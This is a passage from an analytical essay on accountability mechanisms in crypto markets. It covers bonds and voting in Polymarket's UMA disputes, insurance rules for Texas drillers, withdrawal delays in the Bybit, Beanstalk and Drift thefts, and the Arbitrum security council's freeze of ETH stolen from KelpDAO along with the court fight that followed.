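The new rule would probably have made the premature claim about Ukraine less likely. It would not have changed the vote that upheld the claim after a challenger disputed it, because the approved list does not limit who votes or how voters bet.

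By mid-2026, many UMA voters also had bets on Polymarket. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to live Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes.

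Barron's (2026) found conflicts of interest far more often. In 36 of 50 randomly sampled markets that UMA voters had settled over four months, voters had live bets on the question they were deciding. All of those voters voted the way they had bet. This doesn't prove that the bets influenced the votes, because someone who honestly believes the answer is "No" will both bet and vote that way. But a judge in that position would have to step aside. Secret voting doesn't solve the problem, since voters can announce their choice. Barron's describes a market that seemed to move because a voter with about 10% of the votes announced support for "Yes" on the chat service Discord.

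Disputes have also become more frequent and larger. The Defiant counted more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, already more than in all of 2025, although Polymarket's growth could explain some of the increase. In June, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran stalled after the two countries announced an interim agreement. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, explains that the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, and that nine token holders controlled half the votes that would decide whether the interim agreement met that requirement. In July, Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated.

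A larger bond would not solve the problem in the Iran market. A bond punishes false claims, but people who disagree about what "permanent" means will also disagree about which claim is false. Polymarket can publish clarifications after betting has begun, and Nechepurenko found 1,549 of them. But a clarification can itself decide who wins, so it may be better not to offer some bets.

### Compulsory cover for Texas oil and gas producers

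People on Polymarket have never had to cover the full cost of the harm they might cause, so its record cannot show how they would behave if they did. Texas tried something closer to such a requirement with its oil and gas industry.

A small driller can be judgment-proof, like a nearly empty crypto account. It collects the profit while its wells produce, and if they pollute the groundwater or need expensive plugging, it can go bankrupt and leave the bill to others. According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 Texas law required firms to buy private insurance against damage that exceeded their own assets. This insurance works like a bond that the insurer posts for the firm. Insurers base each firm's premium on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, so a risky firm pays more even if it never has an accident.

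*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the state's administrative records to compare how small and large producers responded to the law. Large firms already stood to lose their own assets in an accident, so the law should have changed little for them. If small firms had been taking risks of damage they could not pay for, they should have reacted much more strongly.

Small firms' environmental results improved substantially, and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit. One would expect these results if bankruptcy had been a hidden subsidy for careless drilling.

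The comparison with Polymarket is encouraging only up to a point. Texas regulators know who the drillers are, and no vote can change whether a well is leaking. Even so, the protection was incomplete. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes a wave of abandoned wells after bankruptcies during the pandemic, and a campaigner's warning that taxpayers would have to pay to plug them. The state was basing bond sizes on the number of wells a company had, which is at best a rough guide to cleanup costs.

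Companies can also split themselves up. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, a driller in neighbouring New Mexico that filed for bankruptcy within four years of arriving. Its executives moved assets and liabilities between several companies they managed, and 401 wells remained. Anonymous accounts make splitting up even easier.

### The honest participants a bond shuts out

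The Texas results also illustrate the main objection to bonds. A bond tests whether a firm has money or can persuade an insurer to put it up, and a careful firm may fail that test. Insurers can also withdraw from a market. *Well-Control Coverage Drying Up for Small, Independents in Oil Patch* (Insurance Journal, August 2001) quotes a Houston insurance executive on a growing problem for small operators. The article concerns a different kind of policy from the one the law required, but it shows how requiring every firm to buy cover can force small firms out of the market.

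Boomhower's evidence partly answers the objection. Production moved towards firms with better records, so on average the requirement seems to have pushed out the right producers, but it may also have pushed out some good firms that could not afford the premium. The objection is stronger for the bonds proposed for AI agents, because many agents have only a few dollars to spend.

On Polymarket, shutting people out would also make the results less reliable. A challenger has to match the proposer's bond, so raising the bond increases the cost of correcting a lie as much as the cost of telling one. If the bond were $1 million, a rich liar could post it and wait, and only somebody else with a spare $1 million could object in time. Honest proposers would need much higher fees, because $1 million earns about $11 in two hours at 5% annual interest, and the $2 reward would not cover that lost interest.

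Insurance could let people without much capital post large bonds, as it did in Texas. The accuracy figures for Polymarket's proposers give an idea of the price. On a $750 bond, an insurer's expected loss per proposal would be about $2.25 for a proposer who is right 99.7% of the time and $106.50 for one who is right 85.8% of the time. A careful newcomer with no record would presumably pay the higher price at first. On a $1 million bond, even the reliable proposer would cost the insurer $3,000 per proposal. Customers could also build up a good record on small bets and then use it for one very profitable lie. To guard against that, the insurer would want to know who its customers are, which would make it the kind of gatekeeper that open economies lack.

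People could also pool their money. A thousand people with $1,000 each could post a $1 million bond together. But whoever makes claims on the pool's behalf has only a small share of the deposit at risk and can bet on a false result through a separate account, so the other members would have to supervise that person closely. A few people can also come to control a pool. UMA sets no minimum stake for voters, but the largest wallets still dominate the votes.

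The most promising reply is to scale the bond to the sum at risk, so that small bets stay cheap to settle. UMA's software may already allow some of this. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a contract that can choose the bond and the waiting period for each question within a set range. The *SoK* survey supports raising bonds on appeal, which would keep the first challenge affordable.

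Liu and colleagues go further and move most of the burden from the proposer to the voters. Before a vote, their protocol estimates π, the most that anyone could gain from a false result. If an attacker needs a share α of the votes to control the result, the protocol lets the vote go ahead only when the total stake behind it is at least

π ÷ α.

With UMA's threshold of 65%, a market with $1 million in outstanding bets would need about $1.54 million of stake. Controlling 65% of that means putting $1 million at risk, as much as someone could gain by lying. The protocol also limits how much voters can reuse the same stake across markets. Someone with one unit could back either of two markets that each rely on them for 0.6 units, but not both at once.

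After the vote, winners receive their money immediately, but the voters' stakes stay locked for a while. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that voters backed a false answer, the payout stands, but the protocol slashes those voters' stakes and uses the money to compensate the people they harmed.

Under this arrangement, a proposer with little capital can still make a claim because other people's stakes guarantee it. Those people need payment for checking the facts, so Liu and colleagues simulated how much they would need to be paid, using Polymarket's past disputes and the stakes UMA voters held at the time. The simulation excluded the 24 markets for which UMA did not have enough stake.

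| Average cost of checking one result | Reward that is enough for 99% of the remaining markets |
|---|---|
| $0.20, with the help of AI | about $20 |
| $1, about five minutes of human work | about $120 |
| $4, about 20 minutes of human work | about $480 |

Even the highest reward figure is less than one forfeited $750 bond. Rewards are low partly because the protocol can often rely on one or a few large voters, so it does little to spread power.

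The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions: somebody must appeal every false result in time, the reviewer must judge correctly, and the question must have one right answer, which the Iran market may not have had. Cheaper checking by AI would reduce the rewards, but voters would still have to stake just as much, because the required stake depends on how much money is bet on the result.

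## Delayed settlement: withdrawals and votes that had to wait

Liu and colleagues would let a wrong payout stand and make the voters who backed it pay. Delayed settlement instead holds back the payout, which can work even against an anonymous thief who has no deposit and doesn't fear prosecution.

A delay usually doesn't prevent harm by itself. If nobody is watching, or the people watching have no power to act, the thief collects later. The delay also has to be long enough for people to notice the harm, agree that it is harm and stop it.

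### The Bybit theft

Around 21 February 2025, hackers stole roughly $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean group, which was already converting the money and spreading it across thousands of addresses.

The stolen assets included mETH and cmETH, two tokens from a staking service called mETH Protocol. mETH represents staked ETH, and cmETH represents restaked mETH. According to ChainCatcher's *mETH Protocol* (2025), the thieves exchanged 8,000 mETH for ETH in three trades on decentralised exchanges. They also tried to withdraw 15,000 cmETH through mETH Protocol, which made all users wait eight hours for withdrawals.

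The team paused withdrawals during the wait, then moved the 15,000 cmETH from the thieves' address to a recovery address. The Block's *mETH Protocol announces $43 million recovery from Bybit hack* (2025) valued the tokens at about $43 million. The rescue started when Mudit Gupta, the chief information security officer at the blockchain company Polygon, saw that the tokens were recoverable, and a volunteer security team called SEAL put Gupta in touch with mETH Protocol.

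The same thieves therefore faced a delay on cmETH but not on mETH. If the two tokens were worth about the same, the thieves got away with around $23 million of mETH and lost $43 million of cmETH. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as real thefts offer, though the delay was not the only difference. *How was the 15,000 cmETH stolen from Bybit recovered?* (Haotian, 2025) lists two other safeguards on cmETH, which let the team blacklist addresses and pause withdrawals. Without those powers, the delay would only have postponed the thieves' withdrawal by eight hours.

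The $43 million was less than 3% of the stolen funds but most of what Bybit got back. By August 2026, according to Whale Alert's *Bybit Wins U.S. Court Order to Trace $1.5B Hack Funds* (2026), the exchange said it had recovered $48.4 million in total and frozen another $30.5 million.

### Beanstalk's 24 hours

Beanstalk, a stablecoin project on Ethereum, had a waiting period when an attacker robbed it in April 2022, but the wait came at the wrong point in the process.

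Holders of deposits in Beanstalk voted on changes to its smart contract. An emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect after 24 hours. The attacker submitted harmful proposals, waited a day and only then acquired the votes. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), a loan of about $1 billion gave the attacker around 80% of the voting power. The attacker borrowed the money, voted, carried out the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan in a single transaction.

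This was a flash loan, which the borrower must take out and repay within the same transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the whole transaction fails and the lender loses nothing, so lenders ask for no collateral. The attacker therefore needed almost no money of their own to control a billion dollars' worth of votes.

Estimates of the theft differ because they include different things. Halborn's *Explained* reports that the attacker took $181 million from the project but kept only $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' own account, puts the loss at about $77 million in users' assets, excluding Beanstalk's own tokens.

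The 24-hour waiting period gave watchers little to react to. The proposals had no significant support until the final transaction, which came after the period had ended. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, the attacker also deployed the malicious contract in that transaction.

A wait between acquiring votes and using them would have stopped this attack even with nobody watching. A flash loan can't last beyond one transaction, so a delay of a single block would have ruled it out, and the attacker would have needed another source for the $1 billion. Collateral would have been a bigger obstacle than interest, because a lender would have wanted security and the attacker would have been holding deposits in the system it was about to rob. Borrowing $1 billion for a day at 5% a year costs only about $137,000.

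A holding period does not stop people who already own enough votes to take over. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations run by token votes, found that many of these organisations have such holders. Takeovers are most attractive when the treasury is worth a lot compared with the votes needed to seize it. Stopping these holders requires a delay between the vote and its execution, and somebody who can cancel a harmful decision.

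### What happened to Drift's delay

On 1 April 2026, attackers took over Drift Protocol, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Five people held keys to its administrative controls, and any two of them could approve a change. The attackers tricked two keyholders into signing approvals whose real effect they did not understand, and stored the approvals for later. After using the approvals to take control, the attackers had the exchange accept a nearly worthless token as collateral and withdrew real assets against it.

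BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) traced about $285.3 million to the account that received the withdrawals. Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) puts users' losses at $295.4 million, using prices from just before the attack. The exchange had about $3.8 million in assets left to start repaying users, not counting a separate insurance fund.

Administrative changes had no waiting period when the theft took place. BlockSec's analysis and c4lvin's *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) both give the delay as zero.

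It is less certain that Drift had removed an earlier delay. On 27 March, five days before the theft, Drift moved its controls to a new group of key holders. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the Drift Exploit*, writes that this removed a previous delay, "typically 24 to 72 hours". Hypernative's *The Drift Exploit* (2026) also refers to the removal of a delay. But "typically" sounds like it describes common practice, and neither account gives the length of Drift's old delay. Both accounts come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. In its recovery plan, Drift promises waiting periods for the relaunched exchange but does not mention whether the old exchange had any.

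If Drift did remove a delay, the people the delay was supposed to restrain could switch it off. A waiting period offers better protection if shortening it also requires waiting.

A delay might not have been enough. The Drift team warned users publicly around 18:10 UTC, about two hours after the takeover, and paused the exchange at 18:31. If they had reacted as quickly during an eight-hour wait, like the one at mETH Protocol, they would have had plenty of time. But on 1 April people probably noticed money disappearing, which is much more conspicuous than a pending change of administrator. The switch to a zero delay had been visible on the blockchain for five days without anyone preventing the theft.

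The published accounts also disagree about how quickly the money left. BlockSec and Choudhury describe 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes, which would have left almost no time for anyone to respond. Hypernative reports that the attackers took only $17.5 million in the first 12 minutes and most of the rest over the next two hours. If that is right, a faster pause could have saved most of the money even without delayed settlement. Hypernative sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

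The attackers later met one delay, while moving the proceeds to Ethereum. Wormhole, a service that transfers tokens between blockchains, held two transfers worth about 59 bitcoin and 558 ETH until late July. This was a small part of the haul. Drift traced about 130,000 ETH, worth $293 million, to four wallets the attackers controlled. Most of the money had moved by other routes, chiefly a transfer service run by the stablecoin issuer Circle, which did not hold it in time. A delay on one route holds only the funds that thieves send through it, as had already happened with the 8,000 mETH from Bybit.

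### A week to object on optimistic rollups

A rollup is a network that processes transactions more cheaply outside Ethereum and then posts the results back to it. An optimistic rollup posts each result without proof and treats it as correct unless somebody objects. Anyone moving money from an optimistic rollup to Ethereum therefore has to wait until the time for objections, called the challenge period, is over.

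This resembles the way Polymarket settles bets, with two differences. The period is usually a week rather than two hours, and a challenger submits a fraud proof that software can check, so the outcome doesn't depend on voters who may have money on one side.

L2BEAT, a site that tracks the risks of these networks, warns that in one such design somebody can steal funds if nobody checks the published results. The system needs only one honest participant who can check them, not a majority, and this is a much easier condition to meet than the ones for slashing.

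There is little sign that challenges have ever stopped a real theft on the main networks. Chainscore Labs' *Optimistic Rollups and Challenge Operations* states that nobody has successfully challenged a result on Arbitrum One, one of the best-known rollups, and takes this as proof that the threat deters fraud. That may be right, but the record would look the same if nobody had been in a position to cheat, or if the operators had no wish to. Users of OP Mainnet, another well-known rollup, relied on trusted parties until June 2024, when they gained a way to challenge invalid withdrawals, as reported in The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024).

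Although a computer can check a fraud proof quickly, the wait lasts a week partly because a thief might try to keep the proof out of Ethereum's blocks. Suppose a challenger offers 1 ETH to have the proof included. To suppress it, the thief has to outbid the challenger in every block. At one block every 12 seconds, that costs 300 ETH over an hour and 50,400 ETH over a week. These figures are less reassuring if validators collude to exclude the proof, because the cost of bribing them may not grow with each extra block.

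A challenge also works only against a posted result that doesn't follow from the rollup's own rules. If somebody exploits a faulty lending contract, the rollup records the theft accurately, so there is nothing false to challenge. The thief's withdrawal still waits the usual week, but only someone with special powers over the network can stop it during that time.

Spark's *Challenge Period* explains that ZK rollups avoid the wait by attaching a mathematical proof to each result. Ethereum can check the proof before accepting the result, so withdrawals can be almost immediate. This removes the need for watchers, but again only when the harm is a false result.

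### What honest users pay

Every withdrawal has to wait because nobody can tell in advance which one is the theft. The delay costs little in lost interest, since $1 million at 5% a year earns about $46 in eight hours and $959 in a week. Being unable to sell may matter more, because a token's price can fall a long way in a week.

Delays also add up when one service builds on another. EigenCloud's *Native Restaking Withdrawal Delays* describes the steps for getting restaked ETH out of EigenLayer. Once the validator leaves the exit queue, the owner waits about 27 hours, then up to 9.1 days for Ethereum to process the withdrawal, then another 7 days while EigenLayer holds the ETH in escrow. The total is between 8 and 17 days, plus the time spent in the queue. The waits are there because a service can only slash a stake that its owner has not yet withdrawn. But for an AI agent that earns its money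 from many small, quick payments, waiting days for each one would make the business pointless.

People will therefore pay to avoid waiting, and bridges such as Across and Hop let them exit optimistic rollups quickly. A liquidity provider might pay a customer $9,990 on Ethereum immediately, take over the customer's $10,000 withdrawal, wait out the week, and keep the $10 difference as its fee.

This lets a thief avoid the delay and have spendable money within minutes. If somebody later cancels the withdrawal, the provider takes the loss, so it has a strong reason to check each withdrawal before paying. That may make it a better monitor than a volunteer. But the provider can be wrong, and Chainscore Labs notes that these bridges depend on the rollup's challenge system working properly, so customers have to trust both the bridge and the rollup.

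The amount a provider has available limits the damage, since nobody could take $1.5 billion through a pool holding $20 million. mETH Protocol's *Buffer Pool Upgrade* describes the same limit in the protocol's own design, where a pool covers quick redemptions and everyone returns to the normal queue when it runs out. Small withdrawals are fast in ordinary times, but a very large one has to wait. A thief could still empty the pool, so its size is roughly the sum mETH Protocol is prepared to lose.

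### Defenders who have to wait too

Waiting periods on administrative changes can also delay urgent repairs. If a network's operators discover a flaw and the repair has to wait two weeks, anyone can read the pending repair and work out what the flaw is.

Arbitrum lets its defenders bypass the delay. According to L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice*, any nine of the twelve members of its security council can together change any of the system's contracts immediately, while the normal route takes roughly 17 days. This power is useful in an emergency but dangerous if attackers gain it. The attackers at Drift obtained the same kind of power, although persuading or deceiving nine people out of twelve is much harder than two out of five.

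By contrast, Optimism's *Security Council Charter v0.1*, an early version of the rules for OP Mainnet and related networks, delayed every upgrade by 14 days, including the council's emergency responses. The Optimism Foundation could veto an upgrade during that time. The delay would have given users time to leave if the council turned against them, but it would also have given a thief already exploiting a flaw more time to continue.

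A third approach lets defenders stop actions immediately but not start them. ENS, which provides readable names for Ethereum addresses, has had such a security council. ENS's *Security Council* explains that the council could cancel a malicious proposal but not make proposals of its own. Somebody who captured the council could obstruct the organisation but couldn't use the council's powers to empty the treasury. However, cancelling a proposal doesn't repair a flaw that somebody is already exploiting.

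The power to cancel decisions can expire. The ENS council's veto was due to expire on 24 July 2026. avsa.eth's *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* proposed another two years for the council, but ENS lists that proposal as rejected. If nobody can cancel a decision, a waiting period mainly gives people time to withdraw their own money, which doesn't help a shared treasury.

### Faster attackers and faster monitoring

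AI could speed up both attackers and defenders, but faster preparation by attackers would not make a longer delay necessary, because the clock starts only when somebody requests a withdrawal or submits a change. Choudhury describes six months of groundwork before the Drift theft, including meetings at conferences and a deposit of over $1 million to pass as a trading firm. If AI had cut this to a week, a 24-hour delay would still have given defenders 24 hours.

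Faster attackers matter more where a protection lapses. When Drift changed its key holders on 27 March, the approvals that the attackers had collected became useless, and they needed about three days to get new ones. Software that could collect new approvals in an hour would make even a brief gap in protection dangerous. Faster attackers would also make a repair riskier while it is public but not yet in effect, because they would need less time to turn it into an exploit. And if attacks become cheap enough to attempt in large numbers, reviewers may receive a hundred suspicious withdrawals a day when they can investigate only one.

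Faster monitoring allows shorter delays, at least for harm that software can recognise. At Drift, 146 minutes passed between the takeover and the pause, about 125 of them before the public warning. Hypernative argues that an automatic alert on the change of administrator would have fired within seconds. If so, and if the remaining steps had still taken about 21 minutes, Drift would have needed a delay of perhaps half an hour.

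That estimate is optimistic, because an alert about an unusual but valid change is less convincing than a public drain of funds, and somebody still has to decide whether to act on it. People also need time to reach each other. At mETH Protocol, the person who saw how to recover the tokens did not work there and needed an introduction. Better detection also doesn't shorten the time needed to get past somebody who is blocking objections, so a rollup with quick watchers still couldn't cut its challenge period to a few minutes.

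Software could make the decision too. Hypernative proposes rules that block suspicious changes automatically, for example by refusing a new token as collateral if less than $500,000 is available to trade it. Such a rule would have stopped the token that Drift's attackers used, which had only about $500 available. But the attackers had already put $1 million into appearing legitimate, and attackers who know the threshold can set aside enough money to meet it. If software can also pause all withdrawals, somebody may trigger a pause deliberately to trap other people's money.

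Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal for automated holds backed by human review, most payments could settle quickly, and only suspicious ones would wait for a person. mETH Protocol's design had some of this flexibility. Its withdrawal delay was set to eight hours at the time of the Bybit theft, but Haotian gives the maximum as seven days. A thief's best strategy against such a system is to split a large withdrawal among many accounts, each taking too little to attract attention. In an open economy those accounts cost almost nothing, so the limit on fast withdrawals has to apply to the combined total from all accounts, as it does in a buffer pool.

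## Clawback: the Arbitrum freeze after the KelpDAO theft

Once a thief has got past every waiting period, taking the money back is the only way left to reduce the gain. In April 2026, the Arbitrum network's security council took back about $71 million from attackers probably working for North Korea. Within two weeks, people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea were claiming the same money.

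### From KelpDAO to Arbitrum

KelpDAO is a restaking service. Customers deposit ETH and receive rsETH, a token that represents their share of the deposits. A bridge lets them use rsETH on other blockchains. On 18 April 2026, attackers got a fraudulent message past the bridge's checks and stole 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) explains that the bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm such messages. LayerZero, which supplied the bridge's technology, blamed KelpDAO for this setup. KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's default.

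Selling that much rsETH at once would probably have crashed its price. The attackers instead deposited a large part of it as collateral with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed ETH that they did not intend to repay. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that they borrowed more than $200 million. Estimates of Aave's bad debt range from $190 million to $230 million.

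More than two days later, some of the ETH was still at an address on Arbitrum. According to Coinpedia's *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, nine of the council's twelve members voted to freeze it. The rules require at least nine votes, so the other three members did not necessarily object.

The council's report, Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dates the freeze to 11:26 pm in New York on 21 April. That can't be right, because The Block published its article on the freeze at 12:26 am that day. The Defiant gives 11:26 pm on 20 April, which fits. The council probably mixed up time zones, since it was already 21 April in UTC.

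### What the council did

The council moved the money, although people called this a freeze. Its members used their power to bypass the usual delay and briefly changed one contract, which let them send a transaction as if it came from the attackers' address, without needing the attackers' keys. They then restored the contract.

The council chose to send the 30,766 ETH to an address from which only a later decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it. The same power would have let nine council members send the ETH straight to the victims, or to themselves.

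Releasing the money takes far longer than freezing it. Goverland (2026) estimates about 49 days: a week of discussion, a week for a preliminary vote, three days before the binding vote opens, two weeks of voting, and 18 days before the result takes effect. The delay gives token holders time to catch a mistake, but also gives other people time to claim the money.

### What the thieves kept

At face value, the attackers still had about $221 million after the freeze. They probably had less than that to spend, because they had pledged much of the rsETH to borrow a smaller sum. If they borrowed a little over $200 million and lost $71 million of it, they kept roughly $130 million, plus anything they got for rsETH they hadn't pledged. By the next morning, the investigator ZachXBT had seen them move $1.5 million from Ethereum to Bitcoin through the swap service Thorchain.

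Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), a proposal on Arbitrum's governance forum, reports that on 6 May Aave also liquidated the loans it had traced to the thieves and recovered the rsETH securing them. This reduced the victims' losses but cost the thieves very little, because they had already used the rsETH to borrow better assets.

Recovering a quarter of the money helps victims much more than it deters thieves. If a thief expects no punishment, a theft is unprofitable only when the thief keeps less than the preparation cost. Suppose the preparation costs $1 million, about what Drift's attackers deposited to pass as a trading firm. Victims would then have to recover about 99.7% of a $292 million theft to make it unprofitable.

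### Two groups of victims

The council said it had acted on information from law enforcement about the attacker's identity, and LayerZero publicly attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation. These statements made the freeze easier to defend, but North Korea's creditors also learned from them that the frozen funds might be North Korean money.

On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and others proposed giving the ETH to DeFi United, a fund set up to repair the damage. On 1 May, a lawyer for the creditors served a restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the network. The notice, which the lawyer also posted on the forum (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*), lists three American judgments against North Korea, from 2010, 2015 and 2016. These total about $877 million before interest, so the frozen ETH would pay roughly 8% of that sum.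 DL News' *Aave secures emergency hearing to void ‘catastrophic’ restraining order* describes one group of claimants as the relatives of a killed minister, whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000.

Disobeying the notice would be contempt of court, but it was unclear who would be in contempt, because Arbitrum DAO is a large and changing group of token holders, many of them anonymous. ForkLog (2026) reports that the court papers treated it as a general partnership, a legal form in which each partner can be personally liable for the partnership's debts. A token holder who voted to release the ETH might therefore have been taking a personal risk.

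The preliminary vote went ahead anyway. It ended with 91% in favour of release and about 9% abstaining, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

Aave's American company, Aave LLC, asked the court to cancel the notice. It argued that nobody had proved North Korea's involvement, and that a thief, whoever he is, does not own what he steals. In its filing, quoted in The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze*, the company said that the ETH was taken from Aave's users. The argument about North Korea was awkward for Aave's allies, since the council and LayerZero had both pointed to the attacker's identity.

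A reply to the creditors' lawyer in *[Constitutional] AIP* also argued that theft doesn't transfer ownership, and cited the American commercial code. But it named the holders of rsETH as the rightful owners, whereas Aave had named its own users. The recovery plan would avoid choosing between them by using the ETH to restore the backing of rsETH, which should help both KelpDAO's customers and the people who lent through Aave.

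The way the attackers got the ETH may make the ownership question harder than either argument suggests. The legal code gives a thief no title, but someone who tricks an owner into a sale gets a flawed title that lasts until the owner cancels it. Aave's contracts released the ETH as a loan against collateral that met their rules, so the creditors could argue that this was more like a fraudulent purchase than a theft. Whether tricking a program counts as fraud is also contested, as the Peraire-Bueno acquittal later showed.

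The creditors have a moral case too. They are also victims of North Korea, they have waited between 10 and 16 years for payment, and they rarely find North Korean assets that an American court can reach. But ZachXBT called their lawyers "predatory" and said the old judgments had nothing to do with the hack.

The thieves lose $71 million whoever wins, so the dispute doesn't affect deterrence in this case, but it could in later ones. If a network freezes stolen money and ends up in court, with the victims no better off, its members may decide that doing nothing is safer next time.

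### The ruling of 8 May and what followed

On 8 May, Judge Margaret Garnett of the federal court in Manhattan let the vote continue without deciding who owned the ETH. The order allowed the token holders to transfer it to Aave LLC and protected anyone who voted or took part. The creditors' claim still applies after the transfer. According to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, Aave LLC agreed to obey the notice as if the creditors had served it on the company directly, so it can hold the ETH but can't spend it or pass it on.

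Garnett also put off deciding whether the creditors must post a bond. Aave had asked for at least $300 million, more than four times the value of the ETH, to cover the harm if the restraint turned out to be wrong. New York law already makes a creditor who ties up somebody else's property liable for the resulting damage. A bond would ensure there was money to pay for that damage, but one this large could prevent people with a good claim from pursuing it.

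The order made Aave Labs and its partners change their plan to send the ETH to a wallet with four keyholders from different organisations, any three of whom could move it. Their amended proposal of 11 May would instead send it to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC alone. In the discussion of the binding vote in *[Constitutional] AIP*, L2BEAT's governance team supported the transfer because it would end the DAO's direct involvement, and denied that the court had forced the DAO's decision. Another participant worried about a discrepancy of 0.05 ETH, roughly a hundred dollars. It turned out to be the transaction fee, but the participant doubted that a court would accept that explanation.

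Garnett then asked both sides for further submissions and set the next hearing for 5 June, almost seven weeks after the theft (Lee, *New York Court Delays Ruling on Aave Bid to Unfreeze $71 Million*).

The repair didn't depend entirely on the court. By early May, DeFi United had raised more than 137,700 ETH, worth nearly $327 million, although part of this still depended on the frozen ETH and on votes by other projects. The crypto company Consensys and its founder, Joseph Lubin, gave 30,000 ETH, a network called Mantle lent another 30,000, and LayerZero contributed 5,000. Aave Labs also expected to borrow replacement funds while the frozen ETH was unavailable. People who hadn't caused the loss therefore covered much of it, and a project that expects such a rescue has less reason to pay for a second verifier.

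### The dispute over emergency powers

Hardly anybody in the debate wanted the thieves to keep the money. They disagreed about whether nine people should be able to take it.

Supporters saw the freeze as what a responsible industry ought to do. The security researcher samczsun hoped people would remember it as the day the industry realised that it could both build useful products and protect users. Taylor Monahan, another security expert, thanked everyone involved for depriving North Korea of $70 million. Others pointed out that the council's powers had always been public, so anyone who put money on Arbitrum could have read about them first.

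Robby Greenfield, who also thought the freeze was right, compared it on the forum with Aave's response to the same crisis. Aave's token holders could not change its lending settings quickly enough to contain the damage. Arbitrum's council acted before a vote could have started, and waiting for one would almost certainly have let the thieves get away.

Critics worried about how the council might use this power in future. Duo Nine, the founder of a crypto community, called the freeze good for the victims and bad for decentralisation, because "with good justification any assets on Arbitrum can be taken from your wallet". Greenfield pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing limited this ability to recovering stolen money. Another participant complained that the council had no published criteria or formal threshold for using the power, and wrote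 that "Governance shouldn't rely on luck." Several people asked for a written policy stating who may request a freeze, what evidence the council needs, and how soon a vote must follow.

Greenfield is right that the council's emergency power is broad, although the council used it narrowly here and one reply defended the freeze as a good example of an emergency power with a narrow scope. A written policy would make abuse easier to recognise, and members who broke it might lose their seats. It wouldn't prevent abuse, because any nine members could still change any contract. To prevent it, Arbitrum would need a separate, weaker power, such as one that can hold funds for a few days but can't move them.

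Attackers also have reason to steal the council's power, as happened at Drift, because nine members' keys give access to far more than the $71 million they recovered. Governments may also want the council to use that power for them, perhaps against a political opponent's account. Having moved funds once on information from law enforcement, the council will find it hard to say that it can't do so again.

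The council used the power again after thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the council froze 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens the same day. The assets were worth about $30 million. Brooks (2026) wrote in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* that the freeze had raised fresh questions about who controls the network.

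Binance's proposal for getting the assets back drew on lessons from the KelpDAO case. It included promises to respect any court orders and to cover the legal costs of the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and the company that develops the network. The vote reached quorum on 2 December and was due to close two days later. Even if the proposal passed, the assets could not be returned for at least another 18 days.

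### Cetus, Mango Markets and Binance

Other networks and exchanges have recovered stolen money by different means.

On 22 May 2025, attackers took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. They moved some $60 million to Ethereum, but Sui's validators trapped the other $162 million or so by refusing to process transactions from the attackers' addresses. A week later, holders of about 91% of the stake voted to change the network's software so that the money could go back to Cetus. The exchange reopened in June with the help of a loan from the Sui Foundation.

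This needed far broader agreement than the Arbitrum freeze, and a public vote came before the money moved. It still showed that validators could block a chosen address from the network, which many people had assumed would never happen on a public blockchain.

Mango Markets, a trading platform on Solana, had no such power and bargained instead. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg pushed up the price of Mango's token and borrowed about $114 million against the inflated value. He first proposed terms for returning part of the money and voted for them with tokens taken in the exploit. That proposal failed, but the token holders soon accepted another. Eisenberg returned $67 million and kept $47 million, and the token holders agreed not to pursue criminal charges.

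That promise didn't bind prosecutors, who had Eisenberg arrested that December. The company behind Mango Markets also sued, saying it had agreed under duress. A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He overturned two because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, which doesn't in itself rule out another trial elsewhere. He acquitted Eisenberg of the third charge, wire fraud, because the evidence didn't show that Eisenberg had made a false statement to the platform.

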